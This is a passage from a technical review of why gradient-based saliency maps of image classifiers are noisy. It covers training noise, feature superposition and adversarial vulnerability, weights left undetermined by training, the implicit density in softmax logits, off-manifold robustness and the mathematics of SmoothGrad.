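Depth did affect how much retrained copies of a network disagree. Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing, with 20 copies of each design, one to four convolutional layers, and 4 to 128 filters in the first layer. The ratio of the average gradient map's size to the standard deviation between copies fell as they added layers. It fell most when they introduced ReLUs or max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The ratio rose with width, roughly as the square root of the number of filters, as one would expect if a wider network averages over more paths.

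Shattering can't be the whole cause of this disagreement. A stack of linear layers has a constant gradient, which cannot shatter. Yet Woerl and colleagues found more training noise in such stacks than in the simplest linear models, for which training has a single best solution. They conclude that both the nonlinearity of the function and having many solutions add noise. Kinks may not be essential either. When they replaced the ReLUs in a standard 19-layer network with softplus, a smooth approximation, the ratio was still only 0.59, although that network kept its max-pooling, which also has kinks.

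They use the name "initialization noise" for variation from the starting weights and from the order of the training batches together. Their own figures suggest that batch order contributes most of it. The ratio was 0.694 when both varied and 0.830 when all copies had the same starting weights. To separate the two, let the squared size of the average map be 1. The ratio of 0.694 then implies a total variance of 1/0.694² = 2.08. Fixing the starting weights moves their contribution, V, out of the noise and into the average map, so

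(1 + V)/(2.08 − V) = 0.830² = 0.69,

which gives V = 0.26, about an eighth of the total. The estimate is rough, because it relies on a single set of starting weights and treats averages over many images as if they came from one. Still, knowing the starting weights would tell someone fairly little about which gradient the trained network will have.

Changing other parts of the training recipe made little difference. A simpler optimizer gave a ratio of 0.79, and normalizing the layers differently gave 0.702.

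Averaging the maps of n copies improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so 50 copies improve it about sevenfold. The averaged map is the exact gradient of a larger model whose logits are the average of the copies' logits. But averaging removes only the variation between those copies. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* shows that gradients also differ between models trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

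### Irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs

Several earlier attribution methods were based on the idea that kinks or saturation make saliency maps noisy. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody had tested those causes rigorously. They hypothesized that maps are noisy because ordinary networks don't filter out irrelevant features. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if every ReLU on at least one path from it to the output is active. If a patch of sky or grass produces positive values in the early layers, those values pass through the ReLUs whether or not they help identify the object.

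To test whether gradients can highlight something useless, Kim and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 square of random pixel values, then trained a network on these images. Its accuracy hardly changed. The square was identical in every image, so it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart, but the saliency maps were consistently nonzero there.

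Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful. The gradient in the corner is wrong as a guide to how images relate to labels, but it is exact as a description of the model, because changing those pixels would change the logit. A convolutional network applies the same filters in the corner as everywhere else, and since the square never varied, training did not penalize sensitivity to it.

For ordinary images, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified pictures and blanked out activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background. Blanking the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class much more than blanking the background did. Yet the filters seemed to let background and object features through about equally often. The hypothesis depends on this second observation, but they made it only by looking at pictures of the activations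 and left measuring it to later work.

They also followed the gradient backwards through a large ImageNet classifier. In the layers near the output, irrelevant regions such as a uniform background had fairly small gradients, but these grew as the backward pass multiplied them by each layer's weights. Their remedy, *RectGrad*, therefore intervenes at every layer. It multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient arriving at it and blocks the gradient wherever the product falls below a threshold, typically set to let only the top few percent through. The resulting maps have almost no background speckle. That is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since blocking all but the largest values at every layer would remove speckle whatever its cause.

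### More features than dimensions

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that networks fail to remove irrelevant features. Another possibility is that nearly all the features are useful, but the network doesn't have enough room to represent them separately. A *feature* here means a property that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, rather than a pixel. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it may store more than 20 features by using directions that partly overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works if most features are absent from most inputs, because then few of them interfere at any one time.

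Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set out the arithmetic. If feature i has strength aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, the layer's state is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j means projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature itself, and the rest is interference. They point out that the condition is common and give the example of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that computes 1,000 class logits from 512 numbers.

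The formula also gives the reading's gradient. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is 1, and the derivative with respect to any other aᵢ is the overlap vⱼ·vᵢ. Suppose there are 100 features with random unit directions in 20 dimensions. The squares of a unit vector's components along 20 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/20, or 0.05. A typical overlap is only about 0.22, but the squares of all 99 add up to 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 on average. The other features therefore account for 4.95/(1 + 4.95), or about 83%, of the gradient's squared length.

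Training could arrange the directions better than chance, but this barely helps. For 100 unit vectors in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The vectors' overlaps with themselves contribute only 100, so even in the best arrangement, at least 80% of the total squared gradient lies on other features. With 30 features in the same 20 dimensions, the minimum would be 33%. To get a much cleaner gradient, the network would have to store fewer features, store some of them more weakly, or use more dimensions.

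A ReLU with a negative bias can keep the interference out of the output by turning small spurious readings into zero, but the interference still enters the gradient. When feature j is present, the unit is on and its derivative includes all 99 overlaps, even those with features absent from the image.

The gradient of the reading with respect to the pixels is the gradient of aⱼ plus a weighted sum of the gradients of all the other strengths. A saliency map for fur would then show the pattern for fur with 99 faint, unrelated patterns on top. The model would really respond to those patterns, even though they might look like noise, so this is a version of the idea that grainy maps are accurate. It explains graininess better than it explains changes between nearby inputs, because the overlaps are fixed after training. The argument follows from the formula, and the main experiments on superposition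 have measured robustness to attack, not the graininess of maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

### Superposition and robustness

An attacker can exploit these overlaps. In the example with 100 random directions, suppose every other feature changes by 0.05, each in whichever direction raises the reading of feature j. The overlaps average about 0.18 in size, so the reading rises by 99 × 0.05 × 0.18, or roughly 0.9, nearly as much as if feature j had appeared at full strength. Natural images rarely produce such a coordinated change, but an attack that follows the gradient moves toward it.

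Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, because the model stores more features when each is rarer. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks 10% the size of the input, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should have made the models with more superposition look safer.

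Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition in an artificial classification task, where they could work out the correct class after any change to the input. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct class. Attacks did succeed with fewer dimensions, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92.

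Stevinson and colleagues then trained image transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack meant to turn a truck into a car also lowered the logit for horse and raised the one for ship. Across many attacks on CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between these side effects and the overlaps between class directions was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional models are not typical classifiers, since they classified only 59% of images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional ones. But a similar effect appeared in models without a narrow layer when the researchers strengthened weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that the models effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79,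 so a common form of regularization can increase interference.

The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from toy models. The correlations in the image transformers describe which classes an attack disturbs, not how easily it succeeds, and none of the researchers had a way to change superposition in an ordinary image classifier without changing anything else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

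There is also some evidence that making a model robust reduces superposition. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a real network, they found about twice as much interference in the ordinary model as in its robust counterpart. Robust models were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

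Gorton and Lewis couldn't count the features in ResNet-18, so they estimated superposition by how well a *sparse autoencoder* could reconstruct a layer's activations. This is a second network that tries to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features chosen from a long list, which should be harder when there is more superposition. They compared versions of ResNet-18 trained against attacks of different sizes and found that the more robust versions had smaller reconstruction errors for a given number of active features. They could think of no explanation other than less superposition. One other possibility is that robust models have simpler activations that vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to rebuild. By the reasoning of Stevinson and colleagues, using fewer dimensions could even mean more interference.

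Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to test which features adversarial training removes. The inputs had 30 strong features, with strengths of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with strengths of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at two of them. If something similar happens in image classifiers, it could help explain why adversarial training gives cleaner saliency maps, since a model with fewer features has fewer stray patterns to add to its gradient.

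The perfect match in the toy result is less surprising than it seems. With Elimadi's settings, an attack can change the input by roughly 1, which is at least four times the maximum strength of a weak feature, so the attacks could easily overwhelm the weak features. Image classifiers don't divide features so cleanly into strong and weak, and Elimadi says the next step is to test the explanation in real models.

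## What training leaves undetermined in the gradient

Suppose every training example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is always zero and the label equals x₁. The model x₁ + c·x₂ fits these data perfectly for any value of c. Its gradient is (1, c), so the output doesn't depend on x₂ when c = 0 but is three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁ when c = 3, even though both models make the same predictions on every training example.

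The training method determines c. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. For x₂ this product is always zero, so c keeps its starting value, which is usually random. Neither longer training nor more data from the same line changes c.

*Weight decay* adds a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each step of size η also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The data loss has zero gradient with respect to c, so after T steps c is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 10,000. The weight of x₁ is barely affected, because the gradient of the data loss counteracts the decay. If the data loss is half the mean squared error and x₁² averages 1, that weight settles at 1/(1 + λ), or 0.99.

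The gradient (0.99, 0) correctly describes the model that weight decay selects, just as (1, 3) correctly describes the model with c = 3. But the zero comes from weight decay, not from evidence about x₂. If the label outside the training data is x₁ + 5x₂, weight decay still gives zero, because the effect of x₂ can't be inferred from the training data. For someone who wants to know the relation in the data, the right entry for x₂ would be "unknown", which a saliency map can't display.

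More often, an input does vary, but only slightly. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, the two inputs vary independently, and x₂² averages 0.0001. Starting from zero with η = 0.1, gradient descent recovers only 1% of the coefficient of x₂ in 1,000 steps. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 limits the coefficient to 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), also about 1%, however long training lasts. This ratio is the filter factor of Tikhonov regularization, so a penalty that removes arbitrary coefficients can also remove most of a real one.

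### Leftover weights in ReLU networks

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie on a linear subspace and that training changes only the first layer. Every update to a hidden unit's weights is then a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it lies within the subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. In the perpendicular directions, the gradient is a signed sum of the active units' initial random weights.

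With standard starting weights, the length of this leftover gradient almost certainly lies between √(kℓ/2md) and √(2kℓ/md), where d is the number of inputs, ℓ is the number of perpendicular directions, and k of the m hidden units are active. For 784 inputs, a 28-dimensional subspace and half the units active, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that one fixed direction, determined by the starting weights, can flip the prediction for any input in the subspace. The proof requires many more perpendicular directions than hidden units, so in the example with 784 inputs it covers networks with at most three hidden units. They attribute this restriction to their proof technique, and it does not apply to the bounds on the gradient.

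Smaller starting weights shrink the leftover gradient in proportion, and weight decay shrinks its upper bound by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T. In one experiment, the starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network were divided by increasing factors. The network was trained on points from a 28-dimensional sphere within 784 dimensions, and on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, attacks perpendicular to the data had to change the input more to succeed, while the change needed for attacks within the data subspace stayed about the same.

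Photographs lie only approximately on a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%, so the images vary only a little along most directions. Melamed and colleagues leave the case where images lie on a curved set as an open problem.

In a deeper network, leftover weights can still affect the gradient after training, even though an earlier finding showed that gradients after training were much larger than those before it and uncorrelated with them. The later layers determine how much each first-layer unit contributes to the gradient, so training can combine the same leftover weights into a new, larger mixture that is uncorrelated with the old one. The finding rules out a leftover gradient that stays unchanged, but it doesn't rule out this kind of remixing.

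Another option is to keep the model and discard the undetermined part of its gradient. The set of realistic images is often pictured as a curved surface, the *data manifold*. The directions in which an image can change slightly without leaving the manifold form the *tangent space* at that image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that gradient explanations are easy to manipulate and proposes projecting the gradients onto the tangent space. In the line example, a developer could set c = 100 to make x₁ look unimportant, but the projected gradient is (1, 0) for every c.

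The projected gradient describes what these models have in common, but it leaves out a real sensitivity of the particular model. That sensitivity would matter to an attacker or to anyone who applies the model to inputs with a nonzero x₂. The tangent space is also hard to estimate for datasets like ImageNet, as the same paper notes.

### The part of a logit that softmax cancels

With softmax, training leaves part of a logit's gradient undetermined, even along the data manifold. Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function g to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so no amount of labelled data can determine g.

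The obvious fix is to differentiate a quantity in which g cancels, such as a log-probability or the difference between two logits. Like probability gradients, log-probability gradients shrink as the model becomes certain. With two classes and 99.9% confidence, they are only a thousandth as long as the gradient of the logit difference, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate them. Gradients of logit differences don't shrink just because the model is certain, but the user has to choose a class to compare with. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 possible comparison maps for a gazelle, and the pixels that distinguish it from an impala may not be those that distinguish it from a fireboat.

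Both replies remove only g. The model x₁ + c·x₂ could be a logit difference, and c would be just as undetermined. Fast ripples like the one in x + 0.01 sin(1000x) also remain, as Srinivas and Fleuret note. Similarly, *DiffRatio* (2025) notes that a classifier's estimates of the log ratio between two densities can converge to the true values without their gradients converging to the true gradients, unless the gradients also meet a regularity condition.

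In practice, g is less free than the softmax argument suggests. The last layer of most classifiers computes each logit as zₖ = wₖ·h(x) + bₖ, where all classes share the features h(x). For each training image, the loss changes wₖ in proportion to (pₖ − yₖ)h(x), where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pₖ and the yₖ each add up to 1, so the changes cancel in the sum of all the wₖ. Like c, this sum keeps its starting value under gradient descent alone, and weight decay drives it to zero. Once it is zero, the average logit is the same for every image. The gradient of zᵢ then equals the gradient of the difference between log pᵢ and the average log-probability over all classes, which depends only on the probabilities. Weight decay therefore again determines a part of the gradient that the labels leave open.

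### Logit gradients as gradients of a density

Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation for why logit gradients show recognisable structure even though they could be arbitrary. They start by treating exp(zᵢ(x))/Z as the joint probability density of image x and class i, where the constant Z makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier contains an *implicit density model*, although nobody trained it as one. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of logit i is the gradient of log p(x | i), which points towards images that are more typical of class i under this model. Adding g changes the overall density the model assigns to an image without changing the class probabilities.

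Making an input more typical of a class can weaken the evidence for that class. Suppose two classes of numbers follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 and −1. The logits (x, −x) give the correct class probabilities, and so do the true log-densities, which are −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2 up to a constant. At x = 3, the first class's logit has a gradient of 1 in the first pair, because a larger x is stronger evidence for that class. In the second pair, its gradient is 1 − x = −2, because 3 is far above the class's typical value of 1.

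Weight decay on the last layer favours the logit pair (x, −x), whose average is constant, while the average of the two log-densities, −(x² + 1)/2, varies with x. So the logits of a network with a constant average logit can't equal the true log-densities here, and its gradients can only partly resemble theirs.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that gradients are more structured the better the implicit density matches that of real images. To test this, they used *score matching*, a method from 2005 that fits the gradient of a log-density without needing Z. It adds two terms to the training loss, averaged over the training images:

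- half the squared length of the logit's gradient
- the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to each input, which is lowest when the logit peaks sharply at the training images.

They estimated the second term by comparing the logit at an image with the logit at a noisy copy. Training can make the peaks infinitely sharp if nothing limits this term, so they also penalised its square.

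One experiment compared four versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained to raise the second-derivative term up to a cap, the opposite of score matching, and another had only a penalty on gradient length. Starting from random inputs, the experiment followed the gradient to raise one class's logit, then checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned the result to that class.

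| Training | Test accuracy | Synthesised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Second derivatives raised | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-length penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the synthesised images looked realistic. The ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so it was a poor model of the data. Score matching and the gradient-length penalty both reduced this problem and gave the most legible gradient maps, while the network with raised second derivatives gave the noisiest maps.

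In another test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to pick unimportant pixels for the ordinary network, then replaced those pixels with the image's mean value. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were picked using the score-matched or penalised network's gradients than when they were picked using its own. This is likely because the networks rely on similar parts of the image when the changes are large, and the cleaner gradients locate those parts better. The ordinary network's own gradient is still its exact derivative, so the other gradients can't be more exact in that sense.

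These results are weaker evidence for the density hypothesis than they first appear. Raising a network's second derivatives makes its gradients change rapidly, so the noisy maps from that network would fit almost any explanation. Score matching includes a gradient-length penalty, and in the main comparison that penalty alone did better than score matching and reduced accuracy less. Srinivas and Fleuret call this surprising and infer that the penalty fits the density implicitly, but the shorter gradients could themselves be what helps, whatever happens to the density. The ranking also depends on the settings. Across 20 combinations of penalty strengths for score matching, the share of recognised images ranged from 1% to 86%.

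They advise against explaining classifiers with logit gradients. For anyone who must use them, they recommend taking the gradients from a score-matched or gradient-penalised network and treating them as estimates of how the density of the data changes. They also recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, since a change in a logit again includes g.

A classifier can learn the missing density if its training data contain information about it. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds an artificial noise class to the training set. For the best possible classifier, subtracting the noise class's logit from a real class's logit then cancels g and leaves the log-density of the real class plus a constant.

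### Signal, distractor and the optimal classifier

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposed that the more closely attributions align with the tangent space, the more structured and explanatory they are. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) built on this idea to explain why robust models have legible gradients.

The paper first proves an equivalence between gradients and robustness. The gradient measure is the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold. The robustness measure is the mean squared change in the output caused by the perpendicular part of Gaussian noise, divided by the mean squared change caused by the full noise. The two are equal when the noise is very small. For x₁ + c·x₂, where x₂ is perpendicular to the manifold, both are c²/(1 + c²), which is 90% for c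 = 3 and 1% for c = 0.1. The result follows from a Taylor expansion and holds for any differentiable model, so it can't explain why training would make the share small.

Srinivas and colleagues then divide the pixels of each image into signal and distractor. The *signal* is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels, the *distractor*, are statistically independent of the label. If photographs of cats and dogs have backgrounds unrelated to the animal, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Some datasets have no distractor, for instance because the backgrounds carry information about the class.

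Their main theorem concerns the *Bayes-optimal* classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. It states that this classifier's gradients lie on the signal manifold, and so are zero on the distractor. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

Suppose the log-density of every class has the same derivative, d, with respect to a distractor pixel. The derivative of each of the classifier's log-probabilities with respect to that pixel is then d − Σⱼ p(j | x)d, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The function g cancels from the log-probabilities for the same reason.

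The theorem assumes that the classifier is exactly optimal and that the class densities exist around the manifold as well as on it. Srinivas and colleagues ensure the second condition by adding noise to the data. Their proof also assumes that d is the same for every class, which doesn't follow from their definition of a distractor. A suppressor variable, for example, is independent of the label, yet an optimal classifier uses it to cancel noise in a signal pixel. It is enough to assume that the distractor is also unrelated to the signal within each class, as a randomly chosen background would be.

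Two further claims are hypotheses that the theorem doesn't prove. One is that gradients are legible exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. This can't hold for every kind of data. If images varied only along a pattern of alternating pixels, and that pattern determined the label, the gradient would lie on the signal manifold and still look like static. The claim is more plausible for photographs, where moving along the manifold usually changes an object visibly.

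The other hypothesis is that robust training produces such gradients. A penalty on gradient length penalizes all directions equally, but the classification loss counteracts it only along the manifold, where the network needs slopes to tell the classes apart. The perpendicular part can shrink without increasing that loss, as c did. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for neural networks and rely on experiments.

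### Weak, moderate and excessive robustness

For the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at a range of strengths and with ten random seeds. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. This gave 128 tangent directions at each image, in an input space of 3,072 dimensions. They then added random noise of a fixed length, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

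With little or no regularization, the networks were more sensitive to noise perpendicular to the manifold than to noise along it. Stronger regularization steadily reduced sensitivity to perpendicular noise, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was the same for all the training methods.

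A network can be less sensitive to perpendicular noise than to tangent noise of the same length and still have a gradient that is mostly perpendicular to the manifold, because there are 2,944 perpendicular directions and only 128 tangent ones. If the network were equally sensitive to both, 96% of its gradient's squared length would be perpendicular. To bring this down to half, it would have to be about five times as sensitive to tangent noise as to perpendicular noise.

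Srinivas and colleagues assessed the gradients' legibility without human judges, by comparing them with log-density gradients from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They used a similarity measure that agrees well with human perception. As robustness increased, the similarity rose, peaked at a moderate level of robustness and then declined. The same happened with ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. This fits their account, because excessive regularization also suppresses the slopes that the network needs to recognise objects.

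The log-density gradient is an imperfect standard because it also covers backgrounds, which the optimal classifier's gradient may omit. Another problem is that the main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of the logit gradients over all ten classes. This sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit, which has no effect on the probabilities, so its resemblance to real images isn't evidence of how the network classifies. However, a repeat of the comparison with the gradient for the predicted class showed the same pattern, and the ImageNet comparisons used a single class throughout.

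In a last experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a known distractor, the letter "A", above or below it. Even the ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This is a favourable case for the theory, because the letter had the same shape in every image and so could not help the network read the digit.

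### How work from 2026 relies on these results

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, use a classifier's gradient to correct images while a generator is producing them. They cite the softmax argument as a reason to train this classifier adversarially. But their method follows the gradient of a log-probability, from which g cancels, so ripples and leftover weights are better reasons for adversarial training. The training did matter, since additional correction steps gave inconsistent improvements without it. On CIFAR-10, a single correction with the adversarially trained classifier lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 4.34 to 3.57. A network that they trained to estimate the log-density gradient directly did better, at 3.45.

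Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, look for a small, meaningful change to an image that alters an ordinary classifier's prediction. They measure the size of the change by its effect on the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They justify this by citing the off-manifold account as showing that robustness forces gradients to lie close to the tangent space, but the step from robust training to off-manifold robustness is still a hypothesis. On animal photographs, their altered images scored 8.3 on a similar distance measure, compared with 12.7 for the best of four other methods.

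The off-manifold account also implies that a robust network barely responds to changes off the manifold, so by this measure such changes would be very small. The search of Zaher and colleagues avoids these changes mainly because it considers only images that their generator can produce. An ordinary classifier may respond strongly to changes off the manifold, and explanations of this kind leave those responses out.

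Making a network insensitive to small changes off the manifold also doesn't make it reject images far from it. For example, the model x₁ + 0·x₂ gives the same output however large x₂ becomes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, images drawn from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. The sets had fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

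## Averaging gradients after training: what SmoothGrad and its relatives compute

SmoothGrad leaves the trained network alone and changes only how its gradient is calculated. For an image x and the score S of one class, the steps are:

1. Draw n arrays of random noise, z₁ to zₙ, each the same size as the image. Every entry comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
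2. Add each array to the image and compute the input gradient at each of the n noisy copies.
3. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the settings by eye. A smoothing width of 10–20% of the range of pixel values seemed to keep the maps sharp while preserving the structure of the image, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. The best width varied from image to image. The method helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, though they did not explain why. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses similar settings, with widths of 5–20% and about 50 samples.

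Noise with a width of 15% moves the copies far from the original because it affects every pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noisy copies lie about 0.15 × √150,528 = 58 away from the original, where 1 is the distance covered by moving one value across its whole range. Moving every value by 8 out of 255, as in the random changes of Ghorbani and colleagues, covers a distance of only 12. The copies' distances vary by only about 0.1, so practically none of them is close to the original. SmoothGrad therefore reflects how the network behaves on visibly noisy pictures around the image.

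### The gradient of a blurred model

Let S_σ(x) be the average of S(x + z) over all possible noise arrays z. This is the convolution of S with a Gaussian, a blurred version of the model. To find its derivative with respect to pixel i, raise that pixel by a small amount h, which moves the image to x + heᵢ:

[S_σ(x + heᵢ) − S_σ(x)]/h = average over z of [S(x + z + heᵢ) − S(x + z)]/h.

As h shrinks, the fraction on the right approaches the derivative of S at x + z. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its slopes have a maximum size, and the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. Under these two conditions the limit of the average equals the average of the limits, which gives

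∇S_σ(x) = average over z of ∇S(x + z).

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples and the signs kept. It is the exact gradient of S_σ, which *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) also proves.

A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the height of a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). For the ripple function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a blur of width 0.001 leaves 61% of the ripple, and a blur of width 0.01 leaves practically nothing. A ripple of frequency 10 would lose only 0.5% of its height at the larger width.

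Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded instead that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They wrote the averaged gradient as a Taylor series, the raw gradient plus higher derivatives multiplied by powers of σ, and found no term that represents smoothing. But the smoothing comes from adding the terms up. For the ripple, the series is 1 − σ²ω²/2 + (σ²ω²/2)²/2 − …, which is the expansion of exp(−σ²ω²/2). At a width of 0.001, the first four terms, 1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.021, add up to 0.604, close to the full sum of 0.607. For ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, the series would also wrongly predict that SmoothGrad has no effect. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a smooth function that closely approximates the network.

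The two-input network from the first section shows what happens at a kink. Its gradient jumps from (1, 1) at (0.51, 0.50) to (−2, 4) at (0.50, 0.51), because the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁) switches on. With σ = 0.1, this unit is on in 47.2% of the noisy copies of the first point and in 52.8% of those of the second, while the other unit is practically always on. The smoothed gradients are

- (1, 1) + 3 × 0.472 × (−1, 1) = (−0.42, 2.42) at the first point
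- (1, 1) + 3 × 0.528 × (−1, 1) = (−0.58, 2.58) at the second.

The jump has nearly gone, but neither vector is the gradient on either side of the kink.

SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the best linear fit to the score when every input entry changes independently by an amount of order σ. To see this, suppose we compute the score S(x + z) at many noisy copies of the input x and fit a linear function of the noise z to these scores by least squares. Because the noise entries are independent and have variance σ², the best slopes are the average of z·S(x + z), divided by σ². Integration by parts shows that this equals the average of ∇S(x + z), which is SmoothGrad. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this equality for C-LIME, a method that explains a model by fitting a linear function to its outputs around one input.

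In the example, starting from (0.51, 0.50), raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.37, while lowering x₂ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. The average rate of change across both steps is 2.35, close to the smoothed derivative of 2.42.

### Sampling error and what the guarantees cover

Averaging over a finite number of noisy copies leaves a random error. If a derivative has standard deviation s across copies, its average over n copies has a standard error of s/√n. In the two-input network with σ = 0.1, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 or −2 about equally often, so s is 1.5 and 50 samples give a standard error of 0.21. This is larger than the difference between the smoothed gradients at the two points, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 5,600 samples. Such errors matter less to people viewing a saliency map, because they mostly look for regions, but the ranking of faint pixels can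 be largely random.

Using the same noise arrays for both points cancels much of the error, but only the average over all possible noise is smooth. With 50 copies, the first component of the average still jumps by 3/50, or 0.06, whenever one copy crosses the line x₁ = x₂.

Theorems about SmoothGrad's stability apply to this ideal average. Wang and colleagues show that if the score never exceeds F in size, the smoothed gradient changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives a limit proportional to 1/σ when the raw gradient's length never exceeds G, but its stated value, G/(2σ), is slightly too small. For the function |x|, G = 1, so the limit would be 0.5/σ, but the smoothed slope rises from −0.68 to 0.68 between x = −σ and x = σ, an average rate of 0.68/σ.

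Wang and colleagues' bound is too loose to be useful for photographs. For a class probability, where F is 1, and a width σ of 0.15, the smoothed gradient can change by up to 89 per unit of distance under the bound. The smoothed gradient can't be longer than about 0.8/σ, or 5.3, so two of them can't differ by more than about 10.6. The bound therefore adds no constraint once the image has moved by more than 0.12, which is a hundredth of the distance it moves when every pixel value changes by 8 units.

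The practical benefit doesn't depend on the bound. Wang and colleagues attacked the saliency maps of 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet, changing pixel values by up to 16 units. On most measures, the attacks changed the maps from SmoothGrad and a variant with uniform noise less than they changed the maps from raw gradients and Integrated Gradients.

### Absolute values, squares and variances

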